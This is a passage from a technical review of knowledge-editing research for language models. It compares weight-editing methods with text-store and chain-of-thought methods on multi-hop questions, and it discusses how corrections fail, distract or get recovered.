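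On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge entity first became readable at about layer 9 of 32 on average, at the end of the phrase that describes it. The final answer appeared around layer 14, at the end of the question. In between, mostly in the middle layers, the model passed information about the bridge entity from the end of the phrase to the end of the question. On questions it got wrong despite knowing both facts, the bridge entity appeared around layer 12.

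If a model identifies Japan only in its later layers, it may already have passed the layers that store facts about Japan. Biran and colleagues tested this by back-patching, which takes a hidden state from a later layer, inserts it at the same position in an earlier layer, and lets the model continue from there, giving it a second pass through layers it has already used. For 32% to 66% of the questions models had first answered wrongly, depending on the model and position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

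That figure is an upper limit because the researchers tried many pairs of layers and counted a question as rescued if any pair worked. Someone who did not know the answer could not tell which pair to use. The evidence for "hopping too late" is also mixed. The bridge entity appeared later in failed questions for four of the six models, and slightly earlier for the other two.

### Edits in the wrong layer

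Timing matters even more for an editor such as ROME, which writes a fact into a single layer. He et al. applied ROME's edit at different layers of GPT-J, testing cases where the edited fact was the first hop, as with Lena Hart's citizenship, and cases where it was the second. An edit would affect the second hop if, for example, the developer changed Japan's head of state and a user then asked about the head of state of a Japanese citizen's country.

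| Layers edited | Accuracy when the edited fact comes first | Accuracy when it comes second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 22.5% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% |

Editing early layers works better for facts used in the first hop, and editing late layers works better for facts used in the second. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang et al., 2025) explains why. A ROME edit takes effect only if a vector representing the edited subject reaches the edited layer. If the edit changes Japan's head of state and the question mentions only Lena Hart, the model doesn't represent Japan until a layer after the edited one, so it retrieves the old head of state. WISE edits late layers, so the model may find Lena Hart's old country before it reaches the edit.

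He and colleagues found that moving the edit to a later layer, where it should be better placed for second hops, often stops it from being triggered at all. This is because the key ROME uses to identify a subject depends more on the prompt's wording in later layers. The cosine similarity between the keys for an original prompt and a reworded one fell from about 0.80 at layer 5 to about 0.50 at layer 25.

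He and colleagues also found that an edited model overfits, giving the new fact as the answer to questions that merely depend on it. For example, such a model answers "Japan" when asked for the head of state of Lena Hart's country. To measure this, they removed the first-hop answer from the model's options and counted how many questions it got right. After an edit at layer 5, the number rose from 85 to 121, so the new fact had displaced 30% of the right answers. In the unedited model, the figure was 3%.

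The proposed remedy, redundant editing, is the six-layer version of ROME that improved two-hop accuracy but damaged other facts. It writes the edited fact into several layers, so at least one copy is likely to be in a useful place. But the table shows that the entire gain of 15.5 percentage points came from second-hop edits. When the edited fact came first, accuracy dropped from 28.3% to 23.3% and overfitting increased to 56%, so redundant editing would probably not have helped with Lena Hart.

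### Training a model to use the new fact

Yao and colleagues examined the questions that unedited models fail. In some cases, the bridge entity reached the end of the question but did not trigger the second lookup, and in others it seldom reached the end. Some of the questions Llama 3 8B failed relied on a second fact that it could not use in any other two-hop question either. For these, the bridge entity was readable at the final position only 18% of the time, and then at layer 21 on average. For questions answered correctly, it was readable there 68% of the time, at about layer 13.

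CaKE, an editing method, tries to build the missing route by training the model to use the new fact. For Lena Hart, the training data would include plain statements of her citizenship and two kinds of puzzle. In one kind, a book might mention Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to find the page on which her country appears. It must get from Lena Hart to Japan, then from Japan to the page number. In the other kind, three people might be dressed in red, blue and green, and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green. It must first identify Lena Hart, then recall her citizenship in later layers. The page numbers and colours are arbitrary, so the puzzles do not give away answers to the test questions.

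CaKE trains on this material with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. On MQuAKE's counterfactual questions, Llama 3 8B reached 57.3% with CaKE, compared with 27.6% after LoRA training on the bare facts and 17.6% with ROME. Llama 3 70B reached 53.2% after training on the bare facts and 65.4% with CaKE.

Circuit-based editing controls where the training takes effect instead of adding practice questions. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, first map the parts of the model that take part in a multi-hop answer. They run it on a question such as who is head of state of Fernando Santos's country, and again with Lionel Messi's name in place of his. Every connection $e$ between two parts of the model then gets a score,

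$$\phi(e) \approx \Delta_e \cdot \bar{g}_e.$$

Here $\Delta_e$ is the difference between the signals the connection carries for the two questions. The average gradient $\bar{g}_e$, taken over five points between the two questions, estimates how strongly the loss responds to that signal. The researchers keep the connections with the largest scores (4,000 in GPT-2 Large) and train only the parts of the model that these connections link.

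With this method, GPT-2 Large answered 50.4% of the multi-hop questions, compared with 35.0% with CaKE, but it recalled single facts less often (64.9% against 71.7%). With the larger GPT-J, the method's lead over CaKE shrank to three points. The map starts from the original version of a multi-hop question, so a developer would need some idea of how people will use the fact.

*ACE* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports that an unnamed intermediate entity, such as Japan, activates "query neurons", which activate "value neurons" holding information about the answer. Editing the layers containing both kinds of neuron improved multi-hop accuracy over PMET, an earlier editor, by 9.44% on GPT-J and 37.46% on Qwen3-8B. Leaving the query layers out of the edit reduced performance by 16.51%, and leaving out the value layers reduced it by 40.45%.

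### A word to say or an entity to read

Shi (2026) argues in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* that fine-tuning stores the new fact in a form that the model can output but cannot use in its second lookup, so the model's reasoning doesn't need repair.

MQuAKE scores mix two kinds of question. Suppose an editor trains a model to give "Japan" as the citizenship of Lena Hart, who wrote a certain novel. If a user asks for the citizenship of the novel's author, the answer is "Japan", the word the model was trained to produce. If the user asks for the head of state of the author's country, "Japan" is only the bridge to the answer, which the model already knew before the edit. Shi uses the term "two-hop curse" only for questions of the second kind.

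Most of the test questions are of the easier kind, where the answer is the newly written word. This was true of 241 of the 300 two-hop cases for Qwen2.5-7B, and plain fine-tuning answered such questions correctly 81% to 89% of the time across the models tested. On 213 questions of the harder kind, where the new fact is a bridge to the answer, plain fine-tuning scored 0.30 out of 1 on each of three models, while CaKE scored 0.27, 0.34 and 0.31. CaKE's practice puzzles had therefore hardly helped on the harder questions, despite its high overall scores. Shi did not test ACE or the method of Zhao and colleagues in this way, and some of those methods' gains may also come from the easier questions.

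The errors fit this account. After an edit that moved the origin of gelato to Portugal, models trained with fine-tuning and CaKE still gave Rome as the capital of the country where gelato originated. In 25% to 56% of their errors, the models instead answered with the new bridge entity, which in this example would be Portugal.

To see whether the second lookup still worked, Shi supplied it with the right input. Applied to Lena Hart, the experiment goes as follows.

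1. Run the unedited model on the neutral sentence "This is about Japan" and save the hidden state at "Japan" in one of the middle layers.
2. Run the edited model on the question about the head of state of her country.
3. At the end of the phrase that describes the country, replace the hidden state in the same layer with the saved one.
4. Let the model finish, changing nothing else.

On Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the accuracy of models edited by fine-tuning, CaKE and similar methods from 0.21–0.28 to about 0.55. The unedited model scored 0.51 on the same form of question about its original facts. The other two models also returned to roughly their normal accuracy. Inserting the old country or an unrelated one gave at most 0.20, so the improvement depended on the content of the vector. This is good evidence that the second lookup still works as well after editing as it did before.

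Shi also measured the distance between the hidden state at the bridge phrase, where the second lookup gets its input, and the saved vector for the new entity. In layer 24 of Qwen2.5-7B's 28 layers, the relative squared distance was 0.70 before editing, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.82 after CaKE. Although the edited models had learned to answer "Japan", their hidden states at the bridge phrase represented Japan slightly less well than before. After fine-tuning, the hidden state was closer to the new entity's vector than to the old one's in only 38% of questions.

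Timing still matters in this account. Shi found that inserting the right entity into unedited models helped in the early and middle layers but not in the late ones, which agrees with Biran and colleagues. But a fact must be in the right form as well as the right layer, which might explain why ordering the layers did not work for Balesni and colleagues. They had suggested that a vector suited to producing the word "Hay" may be a poor input for looking up facts about Hay.

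A study of small models gives a reason to limit Shi's claim. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer Transformer from scratch on artificial facts. The model saw every fact on its own but only some of them in two-hop questions. It learned to answer new two-hop questions if it had already combined the second fact with others in training, but always failed if it had seen that fact only on its own.

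In those failures, the second lookup was not intact. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into output, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact from an intermediate result. Japan's head of state is different because a large model has probably been trained on that fact in many contexts. The result fits the complete failure Balesni and colleagues saw when both facts were new. Shi's explanation is therefore most convincing for edits that link a subject to something the model has already learned well.

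### Writing the fact in a usable form

Shi's editor, LEGIBLE, trains the model to represent Japan at the bridge phrase in the way it does when it reads the word "Japan". Let $s$ be Lena Hart, $o$ be Japan and $d(s)$ a description such as "the country of citizenship of Lena Hart". In the edited model, $h_t(d(s))$ is the hidden state at the end of that description in layer $t$. The target $e_t(o)$ is the unedited model's hidden state for "Japan" in the neutral sentence. The first new loss term is the relative distance between them:

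$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} = \frac{\lVert h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\rVert^2}{\lVert e_t(o)\rVert^2}.$$

Another term protects other people's citizenship. For a small set $S'$ of other subjects, it penalises any movement away from the unedited model's state $h_t^{0}$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}} = \frac{1}{|S'|}\sum_{s' \in S'}\frac{\lVert h_t(d(s')) - h_t^{0}(d(s'))\rVert^2}{\lVert h_t^{0}(d(s'))\rVert^2}.$$

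The full loss adds both to the ordinary fine-tuning loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$, which teaches the model to state the fact:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\,(\mathcal{L}_{\text{read}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}).$$

Shi sets $w$ to 3 and uses three other subjects per edit. By layer $t$, the model has finished using the bridge phrase. To find this layer, Shi blocks later positions from attending to the phrase from a given layer onwards, and chooses the earliest layer at which the model keeps at least 90% of its correct answers. For Qwen2.5-7B, this is layer 24. The training includes no multi-hop questions.

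The table shows accuracy on the 213 questions in which the new fact is a bridge. The first row gives the unedited model's score on the same chains with their original facts.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| CaKE | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.63 |

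With LEGIBLE, the models used new facts more successfully than the ones they had learned in their original training. The scoring was lenient, since it accepted the right name anywhere in a short output and in either of two wordings. Stricter scoring rejected any output that also named the bridge or the old answer, which lowered all the scores but did not change their order. On Qwen2.5-7B, LEGIBLE then scored 0.50, the unedited model 0.35 and CaKE 0.14.

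A control experiment supports the explanation as well as the method. Shi changed only the target, from the vector for reading "Japan" to the direction that makes the model output "Japan". Accuracy fell to 0.22 or 0.23, below plain fine-tuning. LEGIBLE also worked on the half-invented questions of Balesni and colleagues, where Llama 3 8B scored 0.49, compared with 0.17 with fine-tuning. The model scored 0.67 when the question named the real thing directly.

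AlphaEdit's scores are surprising because it uses neither practice questions nor a loss at the bridge. It writes the fact into early layers at the subject's name, and Shi found that the bridge phrase then resembled the new entity through most of the layers that matter. These scores are far above the portability of about 10% that Ren and colleagues measured for AlphaEdit on other questions. It also fails almost completely when the edited fact comes second, answering 6% to 12% of the questions when only that fact had changed.

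LEGIBLE is worse than AlphaEdit at keeping an edit from affecting other facts. Shi asked the edited models about the same relation for other subjects, using only questions they had answered correctly before. After editing with LEGIBLE, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 66% correctly and Llama 3 8B 46%, compared with 98% and 99% for AlphaEdit and 39% and 25% for CaKE. Changing Lena Hart's citizenship with LEGIBLE could therefore disrupt a third to a half of the model's correct answers about other people's citizenship. In development tests on Qwen2.5-7B, protecting 30 other subjects instead of three raised the share of answers kept from 64% to 80%.

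### How much of the failure is due to silence

These results weaken premise 4. The same model, taught the same fact and tested on the same silent questions, scores 0.30 with fine-tuning and 0.71 with LEGIBLE. Much of the failure that MQuAKE exposed therefore comes from how editing methods write facts into the model, and a developer can reduce it without making the model write out its steps.

Silent reasoning often fails even without an edit. In Shi's tests, unedited models recalled 86% to 91% of the second facts when asked directly but completed only about half of the two-hop chains. Even LEGIBLE left a gap of at least 15 points. Shi attributes these failures to the same cause, arguing that models store much of their original knowledge in a form suited to output. To test this, Shi used LEGIBLE to rewrite true facts that Qwen2.5-7B had already learned. Accuracy on new questions that used those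 facts as a first hop rose from 0.75 to 0.89, while fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 0.57.

However, rewriting 120 facts of one kind left the model's use of other facts of that kind almost unchanged, at 0.56 compared with 0.54 before, so a developer would have to repair each fact separately. A model that reasons in writing avoids this problem because once it has written "Japan", the word becomes an ordinary input token.

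Nobody has yet shown that LEGIBLE works for longer chains, since Shi's main tests stop at two hops. In a three-hop question, the model would have to find Japan, then its head of state, then something about that person, all in one pass. Qwen2.5-7B keeps using the first bridge until layer 24 of 28, which may leave too few layers to use a second. Circuit-based editing works to some extent on longer chains, but with GPT-2 Large its accuracy fell from 67.9% on two hops to 38.7% on three and 41.5% on four.

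The evidence on large numbers of edits is also thin. Shi mostly trained a separate set of added weights for each case. When one set held 213 rewritten facts, accuracy rose only from 0.75 to 0.81. Zhong and colleagues had found that multi-hop accuracy drops as edits accumulate. With MEMIT, it fell from 11.8% to 5.4% when they edited 3,000 cases at once instead of one, even though the model could write out its steps. No published test of LEGIBLE covers the thousands of successive edits a developer might make over a model's lifetime.

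Correcting faulty procedures is even further from being solved. Like ROME, LEGIBLE needs a named subject, and it also needs a new entity whose vector can serve as the target. An error such as failing to carry a digit in silent arithmetic has neither. Yao and colleagues also limit their work to facts and leave longer mathematical reasoning to future research.

These experiments all edited ordinary language models, not models trained to internalise their reasoning, such as Coconut, CODI or those made by stepwise internalisation. Such training might make a model better at combining facts silently, so that an edit to one fact would change more of the conclusions that depend on it. It might instead teach the model to store those conclusions as separate facts, and Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues expected that editing the simpler facts would not be enough in that case.

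## Correcting facts through written reasoning

A developer who wants a model to treat Lena Hart as a citizen of Japan can store the sentence "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan" outside the model instead of changing its weights. When a user asks who her country's head of state is, the model writes out its reasoning steps and compares them with the stored facts. On the same benchmark, most such methods reach the conclusions that depend on a correction far more often than standard weight edits do. However, they make each answer slower, and a new fact can disrupt the rest of the reasoning.

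### Checking each sub-question against a store

Zhong and colleagues, who built MQuAKE, also proposed the original method of this kind, MeLLo. It would handle the question about Lena Hart like this:

1. The model writes a sub-question, "What is Lena Hart's country of citizenship?", and a tentative answer from its own knowledge, "Portugal".
2. A retriever, which is a program that finds the stored text most similar to a query, returns "Lena Hart is a citizen of Japan".
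3. The model judges whether this fact contradicts its tentative answer. It does, so the model writes "Japan" instead.
4. The model asks itself who Japan's head of state is and answers. The retriever again returns the closest fact in the store, but this time it concerns something else, so the model keeps its answer.

For a question that starts from an entity $e_0$ and follows the relations $r_1, \dots, r_n$, with corrections in a store $\mathcal{E}$, each hop should give

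$$e_i = \begin{cases} o^* & \text{if } (e_{i-1}, r_i, o^*) \in \mathcal{E}, \\ r_i(e_{i-1}) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $o^*$ is the corrected answer and $r_i(e_{i-1})$ is the answer the model already knows. The list of relations stays the same whatever the store contains. Because the model writes "Japan" before the second hop begins, it also avoids the failure Shi found in silent reasoning.

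### Drafting a chain and then repairing it

In MeLLo, the model has to plan its reasoning and deal with corrections at the same time. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2024) introduced EditCoT, in which the model writes a complete chain of reasoning before dealing with corrections. One test question asks which sport is associated with John Farrell's employer, and a correction changes his employer from the Boston Red Sox to FC Groningen, a Dutch football club.

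1. **Draft.** The unedited model answers the question and then writes a chain to support its answer: Farrell manages the Red Sox, and the Red Sox play baseball.
2. **Search and check.** The system looks up each line of the chain in the store. The first line brings up the correction, and the model classifies it as contradicting the chain, supporting it or having nothing to do with it.
3. **Rewrite.** A second model, the editor, receives the question, the chain and the correction. It writes a new chain in which Farrell manages FC Groningen, which plays association football.
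4. **Repeat and answer.** The system checks the new chain in the same way, resolving one conflict per round. When it finds no more conflicts or reaches its limit, the original model answers from the final chain.

The draft justifies an answer the model has already given, so it may not describe how the model reached that answer. This matters less here than usual because the final answer comes from the rewritten chain.

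The editor is a copy of the original model, fine-tuned on a few hundred pairs of reasoning chains that diverge at a known step. The model writes one chain in each pair with Wikipedia articles to consult and the other without them. When Wang and colleagues replaced the trained editor with an ordinary prompt, accuracy on 300 questions fell from 40.3% to 29.7%.

In Farrell's case, EditCoT spoiled a correct chain. The line about football retrieved an unrelated correction, which said that another Dutch club, AGOVV Apeldoorn, plays baseball. The model wrongly classified this as a conflict, and the editor changed the chain to say that Farrell was that club's manager. The researchers checked 200 examples by hand and found only one or two such errors. More often, the draft lacked the step that needed correcting. Asked where the sport played by the club NK Nafta Lendava originated, the model wrote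 about the club's country, so the search did not retrieve the correction about football's origin. In both examples, a reader can see which line went wrong, but if a weight edit fails in a model that doesn't write out its reasoning, the reader sees only a wrong answer.

### Accuracy and cost

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Knowledge Injection for In-Context Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) later tested EditCoT alongside their own method, DecKER. The table combines the two studies' results on MQuAKE-CF-3k, a set of 3,000 counterfactual questions with nearly 2,800 edits. The second study used a slightly revised version of the set. PokeMQA refines MeLLo with a trained detector for relevant facts, and RAE searches a graph of linked facts.

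| Method | Where the new facts are | EditCoT study, Llama 3 8B | DecKER study, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Weights | 11.2% | – |
| ROME | Weights | 4.0% | – |
| MEMIT | Weights | – | 6.8% |
| AlphaEdit | Weights | – | 7.0% |
| MeLLo | Store | 10.0% | 11.0% |
| PokeMQA | Store | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| EditCoT | Store | 35.4% | 36.0% |
| RAE | Store | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| DecKER | Store | – | 57.8% |

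Some of the gap may reflect the damage that thousands of weight edits do to a model. But the gap remains on MQuAKE's set of real changes, which has only 96 edits. On that set, MEMIT scored 44.1%, EditCoT 74.6% and DecKER 80.9%.

Keeping facts as text does not guarantee success. In the first study, MeLLo did no better than fine-tuning, apparently because small models struggle to follow its procedure. The comparison also leaves out LEGIBLE, which beat the other weight-editing methods in Shi's tests. Those tests used shorter questions and mostly corrected one case at a time, while the text stores compared here held thousands of corrections at once.

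A store can also hold corrections that can't be expressed as a subject, a relation and an object, such as changes in the law. In LeKUBE, a Chinese test about these changes, EditCoT correctly answered 58% of the multiple-choice questions on legal scenarios, compared with 38% for ROME and 47% for plain retrieval.

Text corrections, too, can affect answers to unrelated questions. On questions that no stored fact should affect, Llama 3 8B scored 65.2% before editing, 59.7% with EditCoT and 34.3% with plain retrieval, which does not check for conflicts. EditCoT's accuracy on edited questions also fell by about a fifth when the store covered 300 questions instead of one.

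A weight-edited model can answer in one call, while EditCoT needs about ten at its average of 3.65 rounds. It makes one call each for the first answer, the draft and the final answer, plus one for a check and usually one for a rewrite in each round. Its editor is a second model, which takes up additional memory. RAE, the most accurate method in the first study, took more than 20 seconds per question, excluding network delays.

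Fu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, timed several methods on Llama 3 8B with ten corrections. EditCoT took 2.5 times as long to answer as AlphaEdit. Their own method, CoT2Edit, took 1.2 times as long, and needs only one model and one chain of reasoning. Neither text method spent any time making the corrections, but AlphaEdit needed about 124 times as long to make them as to complete one round of answering. By these figures, AlphaEdit's total time would fall below EditCoT's after about 80 rounds and below CoT2Edit's after about 600. The questions came from ZsRE, which asks mainly for single facts, so the text methods would probably be slower on questions that need longer chains of reasoning.

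### When a new fact upsets the plan

Correcting Lena Hart's citizenship should change the names in the model's reasoning but not its plan, which is to find her country and then its head of state. For the DecKER study, Wang and colleagues tested whether the plan survives. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer 300 questions before and after editing, and used GPT-4o-mini to extract the relation behind each written step. If the plan is $(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ before editing and $(r'_1, \dots, r'_m)$ after it, their similarity is

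$$\frac{1}{\max(n,m)} \sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,m)} \cos(r_i, r'_i),$$

where the cosine compares vectors that represent the meaning of each relation. An unchanged plan scores 1. MeLLo, PokeMQA, EditCoT and MEMIT all scored 0.65 or less.

One question is about the occupation of the chairperson of the Palestine Liberation Organization. One false edit makes Regina Ip, a Hong Kong politician, the chairperson, and another makes her a basketball player. With PokeMQA, the model reached "basketball player", then output that the chairperson was actually Mahmoud Abbas and changed its answer. EditCoT's editor replaced a four-line chain with one sentence naming Ip as chairperson, so the plan no longer included the question about her occupation.

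These failures do not show that silent reasoning would have done better. MEMIT had the lowest similarity of the four, even though its new facts were in the weights and the model wrote a chain of thought both times. The similarity measure also exaggerates some changes. If an edited chain drops two redundant steps out of four, its similarity cannot exceed 0.5, even if the remaining plan is sound. No baseline is reported for how similar two plans would be if the model simply answered the same question twice.

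DecKER keeps the plan intact by having the model write it before any correction comes in. The model leaves a numbered blank wherever it would name something it has to recall, and notes what type of thing belongs there: "The chairperson of the Palestine Liberation Organization is (blank 1). The occupation of (blank 1) is (answer)." The system then fills the blanks in order. For each one, it checks whether the best match in the store has a high score and a clear lead over the second-best:

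$$S(d_1) > 1.5 \quad \text{and} \quad S(d_1) - S(d_2) > 0.1.$$

If both conditions hold, it copies the corrected name into the blank. If neither holds, the model fills the blank from its own knowledge. If only one holds, the model determines whether the stored correction applies. This design therefore keeps the plan the same before and after editing.

This separation should also help a person correct the reasoning. They can read the plan on its own, and a record of the process would show which names came from the store and which from the model. But DecKER works on questions that break down into one missing name per step, and it has not yet been extended to tasks such as checking claims or writing long texts.

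### Distracting facts

Retrievers sometimes return irrelevant facts along with the right ones. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA*, measured the effect by giving models the facts they needed along with similar but irrelevant ones. Their method, Reason-KE, trains a model to restate each fact, decide whether it is relevant to the question, apply or ignore it, and then reason to the answer, all in a single chain of thought. Wu and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 to write the 9,218 training chains.

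The table shows average accuracy over two-, three- and four-hop questions, calculated from the reported figures. MeLLo and PokeMQA ran on DeepSeek-V3, which is much larger than the Qwen2.5-7B model used for the other methods.

| Method | No distractors | Fewer | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 43.5% | 36.9% | 35.7% |
| PokeMQA | 53.8% | 47.1% | 45.6% |
| EditCoT | 62.6% | 32.6% | 33.9% |
| RAE | 78.8% | 71.0% | 67.9% |
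| Reason-KE | 93.8% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| Reason-KE, trained to give only the answer | 92.0% | 50.6% | 38.4% |

The last row is the most useful for comparing written and silent reasoning. Both versions of Reason-KE learn from the same facts and questions, but one answers without writing any steps. With only relevant facts in the prompt, the silent version scores less than two points lower. With more distractors, the gap grows to 49 points. So a developer can correct a silent model through its prompt, provided that the retriever rarely returns irrelevant facts.

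Reason-KE's high scores partly reflect easy questions. In 1,852 of the 3,000 cases, one of the supplied facts contains the answer, so the model could copy it. Reason-KE scored about 97% on those cases with or without distractors. By subtraction, its accuracy on the other 1,148 fell from about 89% to 73% when distractors were added. The training questions came from MQuAKE, like the test questions, but none appeared in the test.

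Reason-KE can also go wrong after accepting a correction. In one example, the supplied fact is that NASA manufactures the Volkswagen Caddy, and the question asks where the manufacturer has its headquarters. The model accepted NASA but placed its headquarters in Houston instead of Washington, D.C. The written chain makes it easy to see that the model used the new fact and made its mistake on another fact, which nobody had edited. *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead presents the error as stored knowledge overriding the new fact.

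Reason-KE++ has the model split the question into sub-questions and adds reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{process}} + (1-\alpha) R_{\text{outcome}},$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ scores the final answer and $R_{\text{process}}$ scores the number of sub-questions, their wording and their answers. Average accuracy rose to 95.5%.

The process reward had little effect on accuracy but improved the quality of the written steps. When the researchers rewarded only the final answer and the correct format, 95.6% of final answers were right, but only 29.7% of intermediate answers were. With the full reward, 87.2% of intermediate answers were right. A developer who looked only at final answers could therefore end up with a model whose steps are a poor guide to correcting it. However, Wu and colleagues overstate the result when they say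 that rewarding outcomes alone makes reasoning collapse, because the share of chains with the right number of sub-questions was already low, at 21.1%, and fell only to 19.0%.

CoT2Edit applies similar training to a wider range of corrections, including facts that appear within ordinary passages such as news stories. Fu and colleagues train the model on worked examples, then use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers in the right format. Afterwards, a developer can add facts to the store without further training. On ZsRE, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer to 92% of reworded questions with CoT2Edit, compared with 84% with EditCoT and 79% with AlphaEdit. CoT2Edit left 73% of unrelated answers unchanged, compared with 31% for AlphaEdit. The model needed the training as well as the supplied facts. On another test, it gave the new answer 55% of the time with the facts alone and 94% after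 training.

### Reasoning that rejects a correction

Written reasoning can also undermine an edit to a model's weights. In Ren and colleagues' tests, an edited reasoning model sometimes rejected the new fact while reasoning.

*CRANE* examines this problem in multimodal models, which take images as well as text. In one example, an edit is meant to make the model identify a photo of the Central Library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit appears almost perfect on a common test that feeds the model the expected answer token by token. But when the model writes freely, it identifies the library correctly and rejects the edited answer.

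The table shows how often models gave the corrected answer and based it on the correction when they saw a new photo of the same subject. The correction was either included in the prompt or trained into the weights with LoRA fine-tuning. In the conflict cases, the photo contradicted the correction.

| Model | Built-in written reasoning | Prompt, no conflict | Prompt, conflict | LoRA, no conflict | LoRA, conflict |
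|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-R1 | Yes | 57.2% | 10.8% | 73.4% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | No | 23.7% | 6.1% | 92.4% | 86.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 99.7% | 92.3% | 90.3% | 85.1% |

The paper compares Vision-R1 with LLaVA-1.5 and concludes that only models capable of reasoning against a correction behave this way. Qwen2.5-VL is a counterexample if "reasoning" means a written chain, because it has no built-in chain of thought and resisted corrections in the prompt even more often. The LoRA results fit the conclusion better, since a conflicting image lowered Vision-R1's score by 30 points and the other two models' scores by only five or six. But with ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL's score also fell sharply, by 35 points.

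Weight edits also damaged reasoning. After fine-tuning, LoRA or WISE, none of Vision-R1's outputs followed its normal format for reasoning and answering. When the correction was given in the prompt instead, 85.5% did. The weight-edited models may therefore have scored low partly because their reasoning was damaged, rather than because they reasoned their way to rejecting the correction. The clearest rejections in the study involve facts supplied as text, so text corrections can be rejected too.

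CRANE's remedy retrieves corrections and trains the model to follow them even when the image disagrees. It reached 96.9% in the conflict cases. On multi-hop questions with conflicting images, the model used the corrected name as an intermediate step 96.9% of the time but got the final answer right only 40.8% of the time. When no correction concerned the image, unrelated corrections still influenced about a third of the model's responses.

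### Recovering the old fact step by step

Even when an edited model gives the new answer, a user may be able to get the old one through related questions. *ThinkEval* (Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2025) gives the example of an edit that changes Harry Potter's school from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny, another school in the same fictional world. The edited model may answer "Ilvermorny" when asked where he studied. But if a user asks which house he belonged to, the model answers "Gryffindor", and if the user then asks which school Gryffindor belongs to, it answers "Hogwarts".

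To find such routes, ThinkEval has the unedited model explain its answers step by step and splits the explanations into single facts. People then remove errors and add missing facts. This produces a graph of what the model associates with the fact. Every path from Harry Potter to Hogwarts becomes a series of questions, at most five steps long. Baser and colleagues call an edit "deep" to $n$ steps if no series of $n$ or fewer questions recovers the old fact. In their case study of AlphaEdit, over 80% of samples still revealed the old fact. In their tests of five weight editors, methods struggled to suppress the old fact without disturbing related knowledge that should have stayed.

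It is not always clear what a deeper edit should do. If a model is edited so that Harry Potter went to Ilvermorny, the edit does not settle whether he was never in Gryffindor or Gryffindor is a house at Ilvermorny. After a real change, such as a new citizenship, some old associations become false while others remain true as history. A developer who wants to remove private information has a simpler aim, because the edit fails if the information can be recovered in any way. Storing corrections as text would not meet that aim either, since the old fact stays in the weights. ThinkEval tests only weight editors, but the same questions would probably recover Hogwarts from a model whose only correction was a stored sentence about Ilvermorny.

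Written reasoning therefore obstructs a weight edit, because each step gives the model another chance to recall something that contradicts the new fact, but it also reveals when the edit was shallow. A model that answers without written reasoning might say "Ilvermorny" and appear corrected while still storing the fact that Harry Potter was in Gryffindor. The problem might then go unnoticed until another question depended on that fact. If the model writes that Harry was in Gryffindor and must therefore have gone to Hogwarts, the correction has failed, but the developer can see which stored fact to deal with next. Such an objection is also useful when the edit itself is false, as in the UNAM example, where the model was right about the building.

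## Reasoning from a premise that contradicts stored knowledge

A user who wants a model to set a fact aside for one question can write the supposition into the prompt, without editing the model's weights or adding to a store of corrections. According to premise 5, silent reasoning handles such suppositions badly and tends to fall back on the stored fact. Models do often fail on them, but in the experiment that tests this most directly, they did about as badly with written reasoning as without it.

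### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Researchers use "counterfactual" for three different things. One is a supposition in a prompt, such as "if Paris were in Italy", which the model should treat as true for that question only.

Another such premise is an invented fact used to test knowledge editing, like MQuAKE's claim that James Watt created WALL-E. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) describes a similar test. Researchers rewrite a passage to move a well-known landmark, train added weights on the rewritten passage, and check whether the model then gives the new location or the old one. A lasting edit like this succeeds if the model keeps the false fact.

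"Counterfactual" also describes interventions that show what a model would have answered if its reasoning had been different. In *RFEval* (2026), a language model writes a confident but flawed line of reasoning that stops just before the conclusion. The researchers then give this reasoning to the model being tested, without asking it to suppose anything.

Premise 5 concerns only suppositions in a prompt.

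### One fact to override and another to keep

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The answer is Italy. To reach it, the model needs what the paper calls contextual override, which means setting aside the stored fact that Paris is in France. It also needs selective retrieval, which here means recalling from its weights that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, because the prompt doesn't mention it.

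Let $r_1$ map a landmark to its city and $r_2$ map a city to its country. The supposition replaces $r_2$ with $r_2^*$, which gives Italy for Paris and agrees with $r_2$ for every other city. The model should then compute

$$r_2^*(r_1(\text{Eiffel Tower})) = r_2^*(\text{Paris}) = \text{Italy}.$$

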